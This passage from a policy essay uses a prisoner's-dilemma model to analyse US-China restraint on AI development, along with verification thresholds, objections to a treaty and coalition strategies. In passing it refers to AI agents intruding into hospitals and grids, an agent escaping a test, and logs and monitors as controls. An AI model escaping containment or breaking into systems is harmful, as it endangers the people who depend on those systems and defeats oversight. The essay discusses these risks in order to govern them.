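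As of early December 2026, the compact is a British aim that no other government has joined, and Burnham has not proposed any penalties. Britain's AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. Those standards could matter more than the compact's legal status implies if G20 members endorsed them. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders endorsed non-binding rules on how much capital banks must hold, and most members wrote them into national law. This was partly because each country's regulators had just seen foreign banks' failures damage their own economies, whereas the breaches of 2026 have done much less damage.

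### Why two rivals might both race

Game theory offers a simple explanation of why governments that fear a race might still take part in one. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint, which means keeping their developers within agreed limits, and racing. The numbers below are invented and show only how much each government likes each outcome, with the American payoff first.

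| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and so does China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. A promise alone does not change this, because each side still gains by breaking it.

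Verification can change it. Suppose the two sides agree on restraint, and a government that cheats is caught with probability *p*. Once the other side catches it, that side starts racing as well, and the cheat ends up with 1. A cheat that escapes detection gets 4. The expected payoff from cheating on a rival that keeps its word is:

4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Restraint is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 3*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than one third. Inspectors therefore do not have to catch every violation. With a 20% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.4 and the agreement fails, but with a 50% chance, cheating is worth 2.5 and restraint is the better choice.

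A detection probability *p* above one third is necessary but not always sufficient for restraint, because the calculation assumes that the rival is complying. A government that restrains itself while the other cheats gets 0 if it never finds out, but if it does, it can start racing and get 1. Under these payoffs, restraint is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the rival complies is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ 2*p*.

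| Chance of detecting a cheat | Payoff from cheating on a compliant rival | Confidence needed that the rival complies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | No level is enough |
| 40% | 2.8 | 75% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 12.5% |

Better verification reduces the amount of trust an agreement needs, which is encouraging for the United States and China because they have little trust in each other. But with a 40% chance of detecting violations, each country would have to be 75% sure that the other would show restraint before doing so itself made sense, and it's doubtful that either is.

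The threshold also depends on what a cheat could gain. If racing alone were worth 10, because a lead in AI was decisive, the chance of detection would have to exceed 78%. If it were worth only 3.2, because the rule merely required cheap safeguards such as logs and monitors, about 9% would be enough. If inspectors found the violation so late that the cheat kept part of its lead and ended up with 2, the original threshold would rise from one third to one half. Rules on how agents run are therefore easier to sustain than limits on training, even with equally good inspectors.

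### What the model leaves out

The model treats each country as a single player, but companies do most of the racing. A company may gain from breaking a rule even when its country loses, and it can hide the violation from its own government or lobby to change what the government wants. Restraint between states therefore depends on regulators in each country making cheating unprofitable for companies. Fines and personal liability would deter companies more than anything in the treaty.

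The payoffs also leave out third states. If the United States and China both held back, developers elsewhere could catch up, and each country would worry that the other was quietly supporting those developers. Mutual restraint that at first looks worth 3 to each country might be worth only 2 after a few years. The two countries could also act together against newcomers, particularly by controlling access to chips. This would help stability but anger governments that had never agreed to the limits.

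The payoffs in the table may be wrong, because they depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI is, and much of the argument over a treaty is about what they should be. If racing led to disaster for everyone, even the winner, racing alone would be worth less than restraint, and neither side would need a treaty to stop it. A government that considers the danger imaginary may think mutual racing is better than mutual restraint, and no amount of inspection would then give it a reason to hold back. Trump has called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX", according to Stanciuc.

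An agent that accidentally escapes from a test may look like a deliberate violation, and the victim may abandon the agreement over it. If an honest government had a 10% chance of losing the agreement to a false accusation, restraint would be worth 2.8 to it, and the detection threshold would rise from 33% to 40%. The incident channel can therefore also help preserve the agreement, by letting a government explain an accident promptly and believably.

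Finally, the game is played only once, whereas governments deal with each other for decades. The prospect of future cooperation makes cheating less attractive, but it matters less if leaders believe that the first country to build a much more capable system will win permanently.

### The case against a binding agreement

Opponents worry first that the United States would lose its advantage. It currently leads, and Bessent thinks Chinese developers of AI chips are probably many years behind. A limit on development would tend to preserve that lead if both sides obeyed, which gives China a reason to refuse. But it would also stop the United States from extending its lead, and a treaty that worked badly could let China overtake it. This objection is persuasive against a cap on training but weak against a duty to isolate hacking tests, which the leading American companies have already accepted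 in some form without falling behind.

Democracies also fear that they would obey while a closed rival cheated. Journalists, employees and courts can expose American companies, while Chinese companies face much less of this scrutiny. Inspectors could reduce the imbalance only for what they can see, such as large clusters and major providers' records. It is therefore reasonable to limit binding promises between the two powers to those things and leave the rest to national law. Supporters of a broad treaty have no good answer to the problem of a secret project inside an intelligence agency.

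Another objection is that regulation entrenches large firms. If audits, monitors and reports cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $20 million would spend 50%. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a small firm can run an agent with access to hundreds of hospitals. It would be better to base duties on what an agent is permitted to do, and to make large model providers supply logging and monitoring with their models. Smaller firms would still bear some cost and have fewer lawyers at the negotiations than incumbents. But voluntary agreements have the same problem. Under the White House accord, the six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for the whole industry.

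Some critics worry more about governments. An international body with access to every large data centre would have a new kind of power over companies, and a right to read agents' logs would give governments an excuse for surveillance. Most governments would probably exempt their own security services. Narrow powers and court approval for opening logs would reduce the danger. Critics should also compare a treaty with the present arrangement, in which a handful of executives decide what their agents may do to outsiders. But governments, unlike companies, can imprison people, so this comparison answers the critics only if the limits on governments work in practice.

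The last drawback is slower progress. If a rule delayed by six months a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, about 5,000 people would die because of the delay. That possibility deserves serious weight in any debate about halting training, but it has little bearing on a rule against breaking into other people's computers, since an agent does not need stolen passwords to design a drug. Safety rules can also speed adoption when customers are nervous. Huang made roughly this point at the signing of the White House accord, when he said that safety "is how trust is earned".

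All five objections apply far more strongly to limits on development than to rules of conduct. Many opponents still reject both, partly because they expect a modest agreement to expand. That fear has some basis, since supporters of framework conventions openly hope for such expansion. Negotiators could address it by requiring governments to ratify any limit on training separately.

### Starting without one or both powers

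Other governments do not have to wait for the United States and China. The landmine ban took effect without either country and changed some of the conduct of states that did not join. A coalition on AI agents might begin with the 21 countries whose leaders called for mandatory testing in September, or with the signatories of the Paris Call. Because most of these countries have no leading developer, they would give up little by joining, but their restraint alone would not achieve much.

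The coalition's members would have influence mainly as customers, because a company that wanted to sell to all of them would have to meet their common rules, wherever the company was based. They could also enforce one another's court judgments against developers. But the coalition could not inspect a test in California or Hangzhou, and a developer could keep its riskiest work at home while selling a compliant product abroad.

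The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A large coalition could withstand that pressure better than a single country, particularly if it included the EU. Its rules should apply equally to American, Chinese and domestic companies, which would make a charge of discrimination harder to support. The Netherlands could in theory apply pressure through ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. That would probably be unwise, because the machines contain American technology and the threat would not affect the chips both powers already have.

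A coalition with only one of the two powers would face different problems. If China joined without the United States, American officials would probably see the treaty as a Chinese project and be harder to persuade to join. The United States is unlikely to accept binding limits that China does not. A president could make an agreement without the Senate's consent, but a successor could drop it just as easily, as Trump did with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Biden rejoined it, and Trump withdrew again.

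The two powers could also start by themselves and invite other countries later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, but could not agree on the inspections needed to detect underground explosions. In July 1963, a month after the hotline agreement, they set underground tests aside and agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the others' territory. More than 100 countries later signed the treaty. France and China refused, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

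A similar agreement on agents would leave out training and anything else that required foreign inspectors inside a laboratory. The two governments could begin by promising to keep their agents out of each other's hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems, and to use the incident channel when one got in. Each can watch its own networks for intruders without the other's permission. Working out whose agent it was would be much harder than detecting a nuclear explosion, so the agreement would also need to require each government to search the relevant companies' logs when the other asked.
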